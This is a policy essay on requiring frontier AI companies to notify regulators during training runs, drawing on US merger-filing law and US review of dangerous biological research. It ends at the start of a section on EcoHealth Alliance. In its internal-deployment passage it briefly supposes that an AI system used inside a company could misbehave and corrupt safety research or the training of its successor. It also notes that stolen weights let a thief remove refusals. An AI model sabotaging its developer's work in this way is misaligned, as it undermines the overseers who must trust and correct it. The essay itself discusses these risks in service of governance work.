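# Notifying regulators during frontier AI training: what to file, when, and whether anyone can act on it

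## What a filing during training could tell a government

An in-progress notification is a filing that an AI company makes to a government about a training run, the computing process by which an AI model learns, before or during that run. The duty falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable current models or ones close to them, and it covers the months when a new model exists only on the company's own machines. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models "before and during training", and to share what they could not safely publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Laws and proposals in the United States and the European Union would require some notice of this kind.

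A government can require notification during training with a one-paragraph rule, but it is much harder to specify what a filing must contain, and how early it must arrive, to change what an official does. Both depend on what the company knows, which changes a great deal between the first plan and the release.

### How a frontier model is made

A developer starts by collecting and filtering text, images and code, and by reserving compute, meaning specialised chips and the time to use them. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or multiplication, and the legal thresholds now in use or under discussion are 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Compute is a rough guide to what a model will be able to do, but a company can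 state it before the run starts. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that a developer at this stage already knows when, where and how it will train. If it keeps its Seoul promises, it should also have a prediction of how capable the model will be.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a predictor on a very large body of data. Engineers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. They also save copies of the partly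 trained model, called checkpoints, which they can test while the run continues.

The loss gives the company only a partial forecast. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can predict a model's strength at the end of pretraining. The loss does not depend on the later stage of training that teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. Forecasts from past trends can also become outdated. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of the company's code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so an improvement that once took a year now takes about seven weeks. A company that filed a prediction in 2025 based on the old trend would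 have underestimated its next models, even in good faith.

Post-training turns the raw model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate this with testing until the results satisfy them. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one design in which novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The testers then compare how often each group succeeds.

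The company first learns in detail what it has built at this stage, and even then it may not be sure. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

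A company's staff often start using the model before testing ends, including for AI research, and the company can then observe things that no test shows. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three: how much of the research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and what the compute is used for. The company releases the model to customers last, if at all.

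At the planning stage, a company can accurately report dates, chips and data, but it can do little more than guess how dangerous the model will be. After post-training, it can report a good deal about the danger, but by then its engineers may have been relying on the model for weeks.

### Why release is a late moment to find out

A government may not want to wait for a model's public launch, mainly because developers use models internally before then, and that use can pose risks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, running inside the company from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. More recently, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude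 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that during testing before release the models had helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

The internal version of a model can also be the riskier one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. Internal systems may also be able to read the company's private code, write to experimental code, and start training runs, which no customer's copy can do. A system that misbehaves, or an employee who misuses one, could corrupt the safety research or the training of the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes external oversight of internal use as limited, and the *International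 AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers' knowledge of it is limited too.

Delaney and colleagues add that a company may become reluctant to sell a model that speeds up AI research, since the sale would help its competitors. A duty to notify that begins at release would not apply to a model the company never released.

The risk of theft is another reason to notify regulators during training. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards and train away its refusals. This can happen before the model is released. Early notice offers a chance to check the developer's security before there is much to steal. Delaney and colleagues doubt that an internal model is any easier to steal than a public one, so this reason does not depend on unreleased models being especially vulnerable.

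Finally, testers need time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. Trials that compare people working with and without a model give better evidence than automated tests, as Belfield observes, but they cost more and take longer. An outside team that learns of a model only when it is nearly finished will tend to run the quicker automated tests.

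### What a regulator could do with a warning

A government that knew of a run in advance would have several options:

- It could book testing staff for the weeks when the model will be ready, and line up specialists in biology or computer security.
- It could check security at the data centre, or have its cyber agency help the company guard against spies and saboteurs.
- It could alert other agencies. Belfield mentions police forces, schools and job-retraining services, which would all need longer than a launch day to prepare.
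- It could ask questions, for instance why a training dataset contains biological sequences.
- It could order a delay, where the law gives it that power. A duty to notify does not create one.

Each option requires an agency able to use it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say a government body receiving reports needs secure systems, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. They expect governments to need significant time and talent to develop these capacities.

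### When a filing is useful

Kolt and colleagues say developers should report "decision-relevant information." A stricter but workable test is that a filing is useful if some possible answer in it would change what the regulator does, in time for that action to work.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the test works. Suppose that 1 training run in 10 produces a dangerous model, and that a dangerous model causes 100 units of harm if the regulator does nothing. Stepping in, with testers and a security check, costs 10 units on any run and prevents 60 of the 100 units on a dangerous one. Without a filing, the regulator can treat all runs alike. Never stepping in gives an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 per run, and always stepping in gives 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 14, so the regulator does better never to step in.

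The value of a filing is how much it reduces expected loss when the regulator takes the best action for each possible answer. Intervening reduces expected loss only if the chance of danger exceeds 10/60, or about 17%.

| Filing | Regulator's best response | Expected loss | Value of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never step in | 10 | n/a |
| Identifies every dangerous run correctly | Step in on those runs | 5 | 5 |
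| Flags 80% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones | Step in when flagged | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Accurate answer that moves the chance of danger to 5% or 15%, equally often | Never step in | 10 | 0 |
| Identifies every dangerous run, but so late that stepping in prevents only 8 units | Never step in | 10 | 0 |

The fourth filing is true and informative, since one answer makes danger three times as likely as the other. It still has no value to the regulator, because the probability of danger is below 17% after either answer and the regulator would do nothing in both cases. The fifth filing gives perfect information but arrives late. An agency with no staff to send would get no value from any filing in the table, because it has only one action to choose.

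The test leaves out one benefit of reporting. Kolt and colleagues also expect it to make companies more careful, and a firm that reviews its security because it must describe it has gained something even if no official reads the description. It is unclear how long that effect would last once companies noticed that nobody was reading. Filings that help a government write a better rule next year do pass the test, because they change a later action.

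### The case against a duty to notify

The most obvious objection to filing is the burden. Belfield replies that companies already hold the information and that documenting it costs a small fraction of what a frontier run does. This reply is persuasive for dates and compute but weaker for predictions of danger, because lawyers will want to weigh each sentence. It also leaves out the work of the officials who must read the filings. In the example above, the imperfect warning is worth 3.1 units per run, so a filing would do net harm if its combined burden on the company and the government exceeded that.

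Companies worry more about leaks. The dates and compute in a filing can reveal a company's release plans and costs to its competitors, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss figures shows rivals where the company stands. Belfield would publish some items and send the sensitive ones only to governments. This keeps trade secrets from the public, but it also puts several companies' plans and security arrangements in one government office, which becomes a target.

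A filing can also give a regulator false reassurance. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that specific rules can go out of date and encourage box-ticking, where a company meets the formal requirement but gives the regulator nothing it can use. The paper also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, which makes an empty filing harder to recognise. Empty filings can lead to a worse outcome than no filings at all. Suppose that 1 run in 4 is dangerous and the other invented numbers are unchanged. Without filings, the regulator should now step in every time, for an expected loss of 20. If every company files a statement that it expects no danger, and the regulator believes them all and stays away, the expected loss rises to 25.

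The remaining objection is political. Once a government has a list of every large training run, a short amendment could give it the power to refuse permission, so people who oppose licensing have reason to resist the list. Belfield argues that advance notice could instead protect companies, because governments that learn of powerful models from a company's blog post may overreact with badly aimed restrictions. Both arguments are plausible, but neither has much evidence from AI yet. Merger agencies, reviewers of dangerous biological research and bank supervisors have worked with filings for far longer, so their experience offers a better test of these fears.

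## Merger filings in the United States: a short form, a waiting period and a second request

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) requires companies planning a large merger in the United States to notify the federal government and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) have read these filings since 1978, long enough for economists to measure what the filings achieve and for a court to rule on how much information the agencies may require on the form.

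Mergers that harm competition were illegal long before 1976, but companies did not have to announce them. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes how rivals merged quietly, hoping that their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time the government noticed. The agencies could still sue, but the cases were long, the harm to customers continued in the meantime, and judges often would not break up a completed merger even when it was unlawful. Supporters of the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act compared breaking up merged companies to unscrambling an omelette, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026).

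### From the form to the courtroom

Only deals above a certain size require a filing. Congress raised the minimum from $15 million to $50 million in 2001 and tied it to the growth of the economy, so the figure now changes every year. In February 2025 it rose from $119.5 million to $126.4 million. For some deals, the companies' sales and assets also affect whether a filing is required. The Congressional Research Service cites an FTC analysis suggesting that reportable deals are about 15–20% of all US deals.

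The buyer and the seller usually each file a form. The 1978 version, which is in force again after the dispute described below, requires them to state who the parties are, what the buyer is acquiring and how much each company earns from each product. If both companies sell in the same industry, they must also list where they sell and the buyer's recent acquisitions in that industry. A company's lawyers and accountants already have most of this information.

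The companies must also attach certain existing documents, including their own studies and analyses of the acquisition. It is hard to keep this part of the filing vague, because the documents were written for internal use and the companies cannot lawfully rewrite them when the filing is due. One might be a memo in which an executive told the board that buying a rival would end a price war. The same requirement could work for AI companies, which also write internal memos about what they expect a model to do.

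The waiting period begins once the filing is complete and normally lasts 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. Companies can ask the agencies to end it early if the deal is plainly harmless. The agencies suspended early termination in February 2021 and restored it four years later, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026). In fiscal year 2023, companies asked for early termination in 780 deals and received it in none.

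During the waiting period, staff at both agencies read the form. If they have concerns, they agree which agency will investigate. That agency may then issue a second request, a demand for much more information, which extends the wait. The companies may not complete the deal until both have substantially complied and a further period, usually 30 days, has passed. The average second request cost its recipients $4.3 million and added 7.9 months, according to a 2014 American Bar Association report cited in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The DOJ has since offered a narrower "targeted" version, which lawyers in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* regard as friendlier to business.

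An agency that still objects at the end of its review can negotiate a settlement, often the sale of part of the business, or ask a federal court for an injunction, but it cannot block the merger on its own. If it does neither, the companies may go ahead, although the agencies can still challenge the merger later and occasionally do.

Breaking the rules costs up to $53,088 a day at the 2025 rate. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, describes cases of three kinds:

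- **Acting before the wait is over.** The oil producer EP Energy let its buyer and an affiliated company run important parts of its daily business before the deal closed. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million.
- **Answering falsely.** The home health company Amedisys agreed to pay $1.1 million after the DOJ accused it of wrongly certifying that it had answered a document request in full.
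- **Tampering with the attachments.** The DOJ has sued the investment firm KKR, alleging that it altered some documents, withheld others and sometimes failed to file at all. The maximum penalty is over $650 million, and the case is pending.

The agencies received 31 late "corrective" filings that year. They generally do not seek penalties from a first offender who failed to file by mistake, explains why and corrects the error promptly.

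### How many filings lead to action

The agencies investigate about a tenth of the deals they could pursue, and act against fewer than one in a hundred.

| Fiscal year 2025 | Deals | Share of eligible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,006 | n/a |
| Eligible for a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| Initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement action against a reported deal | 16 | 0.8% |

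The last row is approximate, because some of the actions concern deals that companies reported the year before. The agencies also acted against two unreported deals, for a total of 18 actions. Only five of the 18 led to a contested lawsuit, and in the other 13 the companies settled, restructured the deal or gave it up.

Larger deals are much more likely to get a closer look. Of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, ten led to an investigation and four to a second request. Of the 61 worth between $100 million and $150 million, seven led to an investigation and none to a second request.

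The two-stage design saves a lot of money. Fiscal year 2023 is the easiest year to calculate, because the government used that year's filings for its own estimates. Companies made 3,515 filings, each taking about 37 hours at an estimated $583 an hour, for a total of roughly $76 million. The agencies issued 37 second requests, which at $4.3 million each added about $159 million and brought the total to $235 million. Second requests for all 1,735 eligible deals would have cost about $7.5 billion, some thirty times as much, and the agencies could not have read the replies.

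The agencies' capacity seems limited even now. In fiscal year 2021 the number of reported deals more than doubled, from 1,637 to 3,520, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The next year there were 3,152 reported deals and 47 second requests. Over ten years, the annual number of second requests has stayed between 37 and 66 while filings swung widely, as one would expect if the agencies had enough lawyers and economists for only about that many big investigations. Another possible explanation is that the extra deals in 2021 and 2022 were mostly harmless.

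The annual report lists the agencies' spending but not their staff numbers. The FTC spent $218 million on antitrust work in fiscal year 2025, and the DOJ's Antitrust Division spent $244 million. Both figures were lower than the year before, and both include work unrelated to mergers, such as cartel cases. Filing fees, which ranged from $30,000 to $2.39 million per deal, brought in $564 million, more than the two antitrust budgets combined. Even with this much money, the agencies conduct only a few dozen in-depth merger reviews a year.

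### What happened when smaller deals stopped filing

The best evidence that the filings matter comes from a natural experiment in 2001, when Congress raised the filing threshold and the number of notifications fell by about 70%. The substantive law did not change, so a harmful $30 million merger was still illegal, but the companies no longer had to report it.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses the change as a natural experiment. It compares newly exempt deals, which companies had to report until 2001, with deals large enough to need a filing throughout. This controls for anything that affected all mergers, such as the end of the dot-com boom. The comparison could still mislead if small companies of every kind had begun merging more often for some other reason. Wollmann therefore also compares mergers between companies in the same industry, which are the most likely to harm competition,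 with mergers between companies in different industries. If the exemption caused the increase in mergers, the increase should appear only among small mergers between competitors.

Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply among those deals. The *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the increase at about 324 mergers between competitors a year. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. On this reading, the main benefit of the old filings was to deter companies from attempting deals they expected an agency to examine, and the 16 enforcement actions in the table above would be a poor measure of the system's effect.

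Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, disputed this. He doubted that the agencies had deterred so many mergers, since they had blocked very few even before the change, and he argued that other causes could explain the pattern. He also objected that more mergers between competitors do not by themselves prove that customers paid more. The point about blocked mergers is weaker than it looks, because the appendix explains that the companies in most challenged mergers restructure the deal instead of abandoning it, and a count of blocked deals leaves those out. But Stapp was right that the 2019 paper measured mergers and not their effects on customers.

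Wollmann's later work on dialysis clinics fills some of that gap. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and cannot travel far, so a merger of two small local clinics can leave them with no alternative. According to a summary in Microeconomic Insights, mergers exempt from reporting almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and reduced the quality of care, while the agencies policed reported mergers effectively. Reporting every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost about $10 million and brought benefits of roughly $2 billion. These figures come from one unusually local industry, so the ratio of 200 to 1 should not be applied to mergers in general.

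Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2024), in *Stealth Mergers*, found that unreported mergers were followed by lower research spending and greater concentration. ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023) reports similar evidence from many of the countries that relaxed their notification rules after the United States did.

Securities law requires public companies to tell investors about acquisitions above certain sizes. In *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, Barrios and Wollmann (2022) compared deals above and below those thresholds and found that disclosing a merger to investors increased the risk of antitrust action. They also estimated that companies left $2.3 trillion of mergers undisclosed between 2002 and 2016. Regulators evidently do learn from public announcements, which helps where no filing exists, but companies can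 often avoid making them. An AI company can keep a training run quiet even more easily, because the run involves no seller or shareholder vote, and there are no customers to inform until the company has something to sell.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it, and the FTC told the Texas court that firms structure deals to avoid review. A newer method is the "reverse acquihire", in which one company hires another's key employees and licenses its technology without buying the company, so the deal falls outside the legal definition of a merger. In March 2026 the agencies asked the public whether the filing rules should cover such arrangements. Drafters of an AI rule should expect similar avoidance, such as a company splitting one large training run into two smaller ones on paper.

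### The longer form of 2025

All this evidence concerns who must file. It shows very little about how much a filing should contain, and the agencies recently lost a court case on that subject.

In 2023 the FTC proposed the first complete revision of the form, with 34 new categories of information. It estimated that an average filing would take 144 hours instead of 37. Hundreds of people and organisations commented, and many objected. In October 2024 the commissioners unanimously adopted a final rule with about 20 new categories. As well as supplying records, filers now had to explain in writing why they wanted the deal, where their businesses overlapped and which of them supplied the other. They also had to identify certain officers and directors, search the files of the employee leading the deal, and report subsidies from some foreign governments.

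Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, stressed items that the old form had largely missed, including people with influence behind complicated ownership structures, products still in development with no revenue, and series of small purchases by the same buyer. The Justice Department said the changes would close "critical gaps" in what the agencies could see during the first review.

According to Akerman, a law firm, the FTC estimated the burden by surveying 15 government lawyers who had recently prepared filings in private practice. The average increase was 68 hours, ranging from 10 for some simple transactions to 121 for buyers whose businesses overlapped with the target's. That brought the average filing to 105 hours and added $39,644 to its cost, or about $139 million a year in total. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thought the true increase was far larger.

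Godoy (2026), in *US court blocks expanded merger disclosure rule*, reported that dealmakers had rushed to file before the new form took effect on 10 February 2025. Monthly figures support this. Companies reported 213 deals that February, up from 139 a year earlier, and 75 in March, down from 123.

The Chamber and other business groups had already sued. On 12 February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the rule for the whole country, in a ruling by Judge Jeremy Kernodle. The HSR Act allows the FTC to require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for deciding whether a deal may be illegal. Relying on earlier decisions about similar wording, the judge held that the benefits of the new questions therefore had to reasonably outweigh their costs. He found the benefits "illusory or, at least, unsubstantiated", mainly for these reasons:

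- The FTC's lawyers, asked repeatedly, could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have stopped.
- The agency relied on a study of hospital mergers that had later raised prices. But it had issued second requests in those cases, so the old form had done its job. The agency had then lacked resources or strong enough evidence, or had made a mistake.
- About 92% of reported deals never led to an investigation, so nearly all the extra work would fall on companies whose answers the agencies had no use for.
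- The FTC had not properly explained why it could not ask for voluntary submissions, or use second requests, in the few cases that needed more detail.

The judge was in effect applying the usefulness test from the previous section, which is whether another answer would have changed what the agency did. The FTC called his demand for an example "insanely lofty", and in asking for a stay it argued that he had applied the wrong standard, as WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026) explains. The FTC has a point, because a harmful merger that nobody investigated does not appear on any list of illegal mergers, so the best examples are also the hardest to find. The cost also looks small beside the $2.5 trillion of deals reported in 2025, and preventing a few bad mergers could repay it. But the FTC had claimed to have compared its old files and found information that would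 have changed its decisions, and if it had, it could have described a case or two.

Comparing the extra questions with second requests makes the judge's view easier to understand. On the estimates above, the questions would have cost all filers together nearly as much as the 37 second requests of 2023 cost their recipients, and most of the money would have been spent on information about harmless deals. For that reason, NetChoice (2026), a technology industry group, wants the first form to remain a streamlined screen.

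The old form is back in use. In March 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, and in May it paused the appeal at the FTC's request, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026). The FTC told the court that it aimed to publish any new proposal by the end of the year. The agencies still accept the longer form from companies that choose to use it.

If a US statute let a new AI regulator demand what is "necessary and appropriate", companies could challenge its form on the same ground as in this case, and in its first year the regulator would have no record of past decisions with which to defend the form. It would be wise to start with few questions and record which answers led staff to act.

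### What the agencies must keep secret

The HSR Act exempts filings from freedom of information requests and forbids the agencies to make them public. The main exceptions are that the agencies may use the material in a court or administrative proceeding and that Congress may obtain it. Federal appeals courts ruled in 1985 that the agencies may not share filings even with state attorneys general, so states, like foreign regulators, generally need the companies' consent to see them. The FTC publishes a notice of each early termination it grants, so companies that receive one give up some privacy.

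This works well for companies and probably makes the attached documents franker. The drawback for everyone else is that the agencies rarely explain why they let a deal through after a long investigation. Akin Gump's *Agency Time Report* (2026) counted 16 announced enforcement actions in 2025 and only two statements explaining a decision to close an investigation, although the agencies had issued an average of more than 52 second requests a year between 2021 and 2024. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the agencies examined the other deals closely and found them harmless or ran out of time.

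AI companies would be asking for stronger secrecy than merging companies get. Merging companies have often announced the deal by the time they file, so the law mainly protects the details. For a training run, even the basic facts in a filing can help a competitor. An exception for court proceedings would also worry an AI company more, since a lawsuit could reveal a model before its launch.

### What an AI regulator would lack

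Merger officials know what would make a deal illegal. The Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. For part of this test, the agencies' 2023 guidelines use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the companies in a market. If four companies have shares of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, the index is 900 + 625 + 625 + 400 = 2,550. If a company with 25% buys the one with 20%, the index rises by 2 × 25 × 20 = 1,000. Under the guidelines, the agencies presume harm when a merger raises the index by more than 100, to a level above 1,800, and the companies can then try to prove otherwise. Deciding what counts as the market is the difficult part, but an official can make a first estimate within days of reading the form.

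An AI regulator has no such calculation to make. A compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP determines who files, but crossing it does not make a training run harmful. A law could set a substantive standard, for example that a model must not give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. But nobody can apply that standard to a training plan, and testers may disagree about whether a finished model meets it.

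Merger agencies sometimes have to judge products that are not yet on sale. In August 2025 the FTC challenged a $945 million purchase by the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences, arguing that it would unite the only two companies with ongoing clinical trials of a valve for a potentially fatal heart condition. A court blocked the purchase and the companies abandoned it. The FTC knew what the devices were for, who was developing them and how far the trials had gone, whereas a regulator reading about a training run in its first week would know the size of the computer and the company's own forecast.

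AI training also lacks precedent, which matters more than the trial figures suggest. Companies gave up or changed most of the challenged deals in 2025 without a contested lawsuit, presumably because their lawyers could guess how a judge would rule. The first AI company to receive an objection would have much less reason to back down. Even with decades of case law, the agencies can lose. A court ruled against the FTC in its 2025 challenge to a merger of two makers of medical device coatings, though the buyer sold part of its business anyway.

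Whether an AI regulator could go to court depends on the statute. This affects how Wollmann's results apply to AI. Companies avoided certain mergers because a filing could lead to an investigation and then a lawsuit. A notice to an office that can only read it would provide some information but probably little deterrence. The merger evidence therefore does not support an AI notice law without enforcement.

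The biggest difference is that companies can't complete a merger during the agencies' waiting period, whereas a training run continues during review unless the law requires a wait. In the earlier example, a cluster of 100,000 chips completed 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so an official who took the usual 30 days to review a notice filed at the start would finish after the run did. Making the company wait before it begins would solve this, but that is when a filing can include the least information about the model, and very expensive chips would sit idle unless the company had other work for them. Some proposals from 2026 would instead require a wait between one generation of models and the next.

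The law would also have to specify what the company may do during such a wait. In EP Energy's case, the buyer was running parts of the business before the deal had closed. An AI company that postpones a launch while its engineers use the model every day is doing something similar, and a rule that delays only the public release would permit it.

In other respects an AI regulator would have an easier task. Deleting a model's weights is simpler than separating two merged companies, provided that nobody has stolen or published them and that the model has not already helped to build its successor. There would also be far fewer filings. If each of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul promises filed ten times a year, the total would be 160, about 8% of the merger caseload. Judge Kernodle's strongest objection to the long form was that thousands of harmless filers would pay for information about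 a few risky ones. That objection would be much weaker for 160 filings from some of the world's best-funded companies. If the agency had staff who understood the answers, it could ask follow-up questions about a third or a half of the filings.

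## Review of dangerous biological research: relying on scientists to report themselves

Whether merging companies must notify the government depends mainly on the merger's price, which both companies know. Since 2012, US federal policies on dangerous biological research have required scientists, their universities or the agencies that fund them to predict whether an experiment could produce something harmful, which is much less certain than a price. If they predict that it will not, the project usually goes ahead without special review.

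The policies cover two overlapping kinds of work. Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The controversy concerns the small part of it that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do this work to learn how pathogens might change in nature and to prepare for it. In *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, found broad agreement that such research carries risks of accident and misuse, but no such agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments.

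### The bird flu papers of 2011

In 2011, two teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* about altered bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led the team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in the United States. Both teams had funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the government, examined the work only that autumn, when the papers were ready to publish. In December it recommended publishing the conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. The researchers revised their papers. In March 2012 a majority of the board supported publication, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

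The board could only give advice, and it did so after the viruses existed, too late to affect whether a laboratory made them or how safely. The main decision left was how much of the research to publish.

### Moving the decision earlier

In March 2012 the US government told its funding agencies to search their own grants for dual-use research of concern. A project counted if it used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making a disease harder to treat. A second policy, in 2014, made universities and other research institutions responsible for the initial review. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), scientists had to identify work that might qualify, their institutions assessed the risk and drafted a plan to reduce it, and the funding agency approved the plan.

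Anyone can check whether a pathogen is on a list, but predicting the effect of an experiment takes judgement. A list also misses pathogens that nobody has added yet.

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. NIH identified 21 affected projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens made more virulent or transmissible that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death.

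The framework applied before any money was paid out. Staff at the funding agency read each proposal and decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a pathogen. If so, they referred it to a review group within HHS, which weighed the risks and benefits, looked for safer ways to answer the same question and considered whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The funding agency did not have to follow the group's recommendation, but it had to report its decision to the group and to the White House science office.

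Once the project began, the funding agency monitored it like any other grant. HHS officials told GAO that they might also require the agency to report unexpected results.

### Three projects in almost five years

By September 2022, the HHS group had reviewed three proposals, all for influenza research and all from one part of NIH, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Two were older projects covered by the 2014 pause, so the group had reviewed only one other proposal in almost five years. It found that proposal acceptable with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after a revision removed all the enhanced-pathogen work.

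The number was probably so small for several reasons. The definition was narrow, covering only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The framework also excluded natural pathogens, disease surveillance and vaccine production. It applied only to research funded by HHS, and two other HHS agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration, told GAO that they did not typically fund such work or had not done so.

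The referral process could also have kept the number down. The review group saw only the proposals that funding agencies sent it, so a mistaken decision not to refer a project would normally stay hidden.

Some scientists may also have avoided the review by designing safer experiments. That would be a success, similar to the deterrence that Wollmann found in merger filings, but it would produce the same low count as a referral system that missed dangerous projects. Telling the two apart would require comparing the proposals that NIH referred with those it did not. The fall from 21 projects to three doesn't show which happened, since the pause covered a wider range of experiments.

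### How likely is "reasonably anticipated"?

GAO's main criticism in 2023 was that HHS had never explained how likely a dangerous result had to be to count as "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some readers would take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. HHS and CDC officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials considered the criteria well defined, although NIAID had told its staff in its own written guidance to "err on the side of inclusion".

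An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the reading. Suppose an agency receives 100 proposals. Two have a 95% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen, eight have a 60% chance, 30 have a 20% chance and 60 have a 2% chance. If all 100 went ahead, about 14 would be expected to produce a dangerous pathogen.

| Reading of "reasonably anticipated" | Proposals referred | Share of expected dangerous results in the referred proposals |
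|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (over 90%) | 2 | 14% |
| More likely than not (over 50%) | 10 | 48% |
| A real possibility (over 10%) | 40 | 91% |

The strictest reading misses most of the danger, and the loosest requires 20 times as many reviews. Even under the loosest reading, about one in eleven dangerous results comes from a project that everybody considered very safe. The table also assumes that staff know the probabilities, but they would have to estimate them, often with help from the scientist applying for the funding.

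GAO also criticised the secrecy of the review. HHS did not publish the qualifications of the group's members or explain how they applied the criteria, so the auditors could not tell whether the group had the right expertise. Officials replied that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this research and that reviewers needed to speak candidly. GAO thought HHS could describe the members' expertise without naming them.

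In February 2022, the government asked NSABB to evaluate both the 2017 framework and the dual-use policies (NSABB, 2023). The following year, the board recommended national review of any work reasonably anticipated to turn a pathogen into a likely pandemic threat, even if the original microbe was not one. It also recommended ending the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work. More projects would have qualified for review under these changes, but the process would still have begun with a prediction of what the work would produce.

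HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to set a standard, and GAO reported that the department had not carried it out by December 2025. The White House went further in its 2024 policy, which covered outcomes that experts in the field would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood" and excluded those they thought technically possible but highly unlikely. This standard is close to the bottom row of the table, though the policy did not give a percentage.

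### An unexpected result at EcoHealth Alliance

The closest precedent for reporting while work is under way comes from a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies how diseases emerge from wildlife. NIH began funding its research on bat coronaviruses in 2014, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) traces what happened to a reporting requirement in that grant, but does not assess the science.

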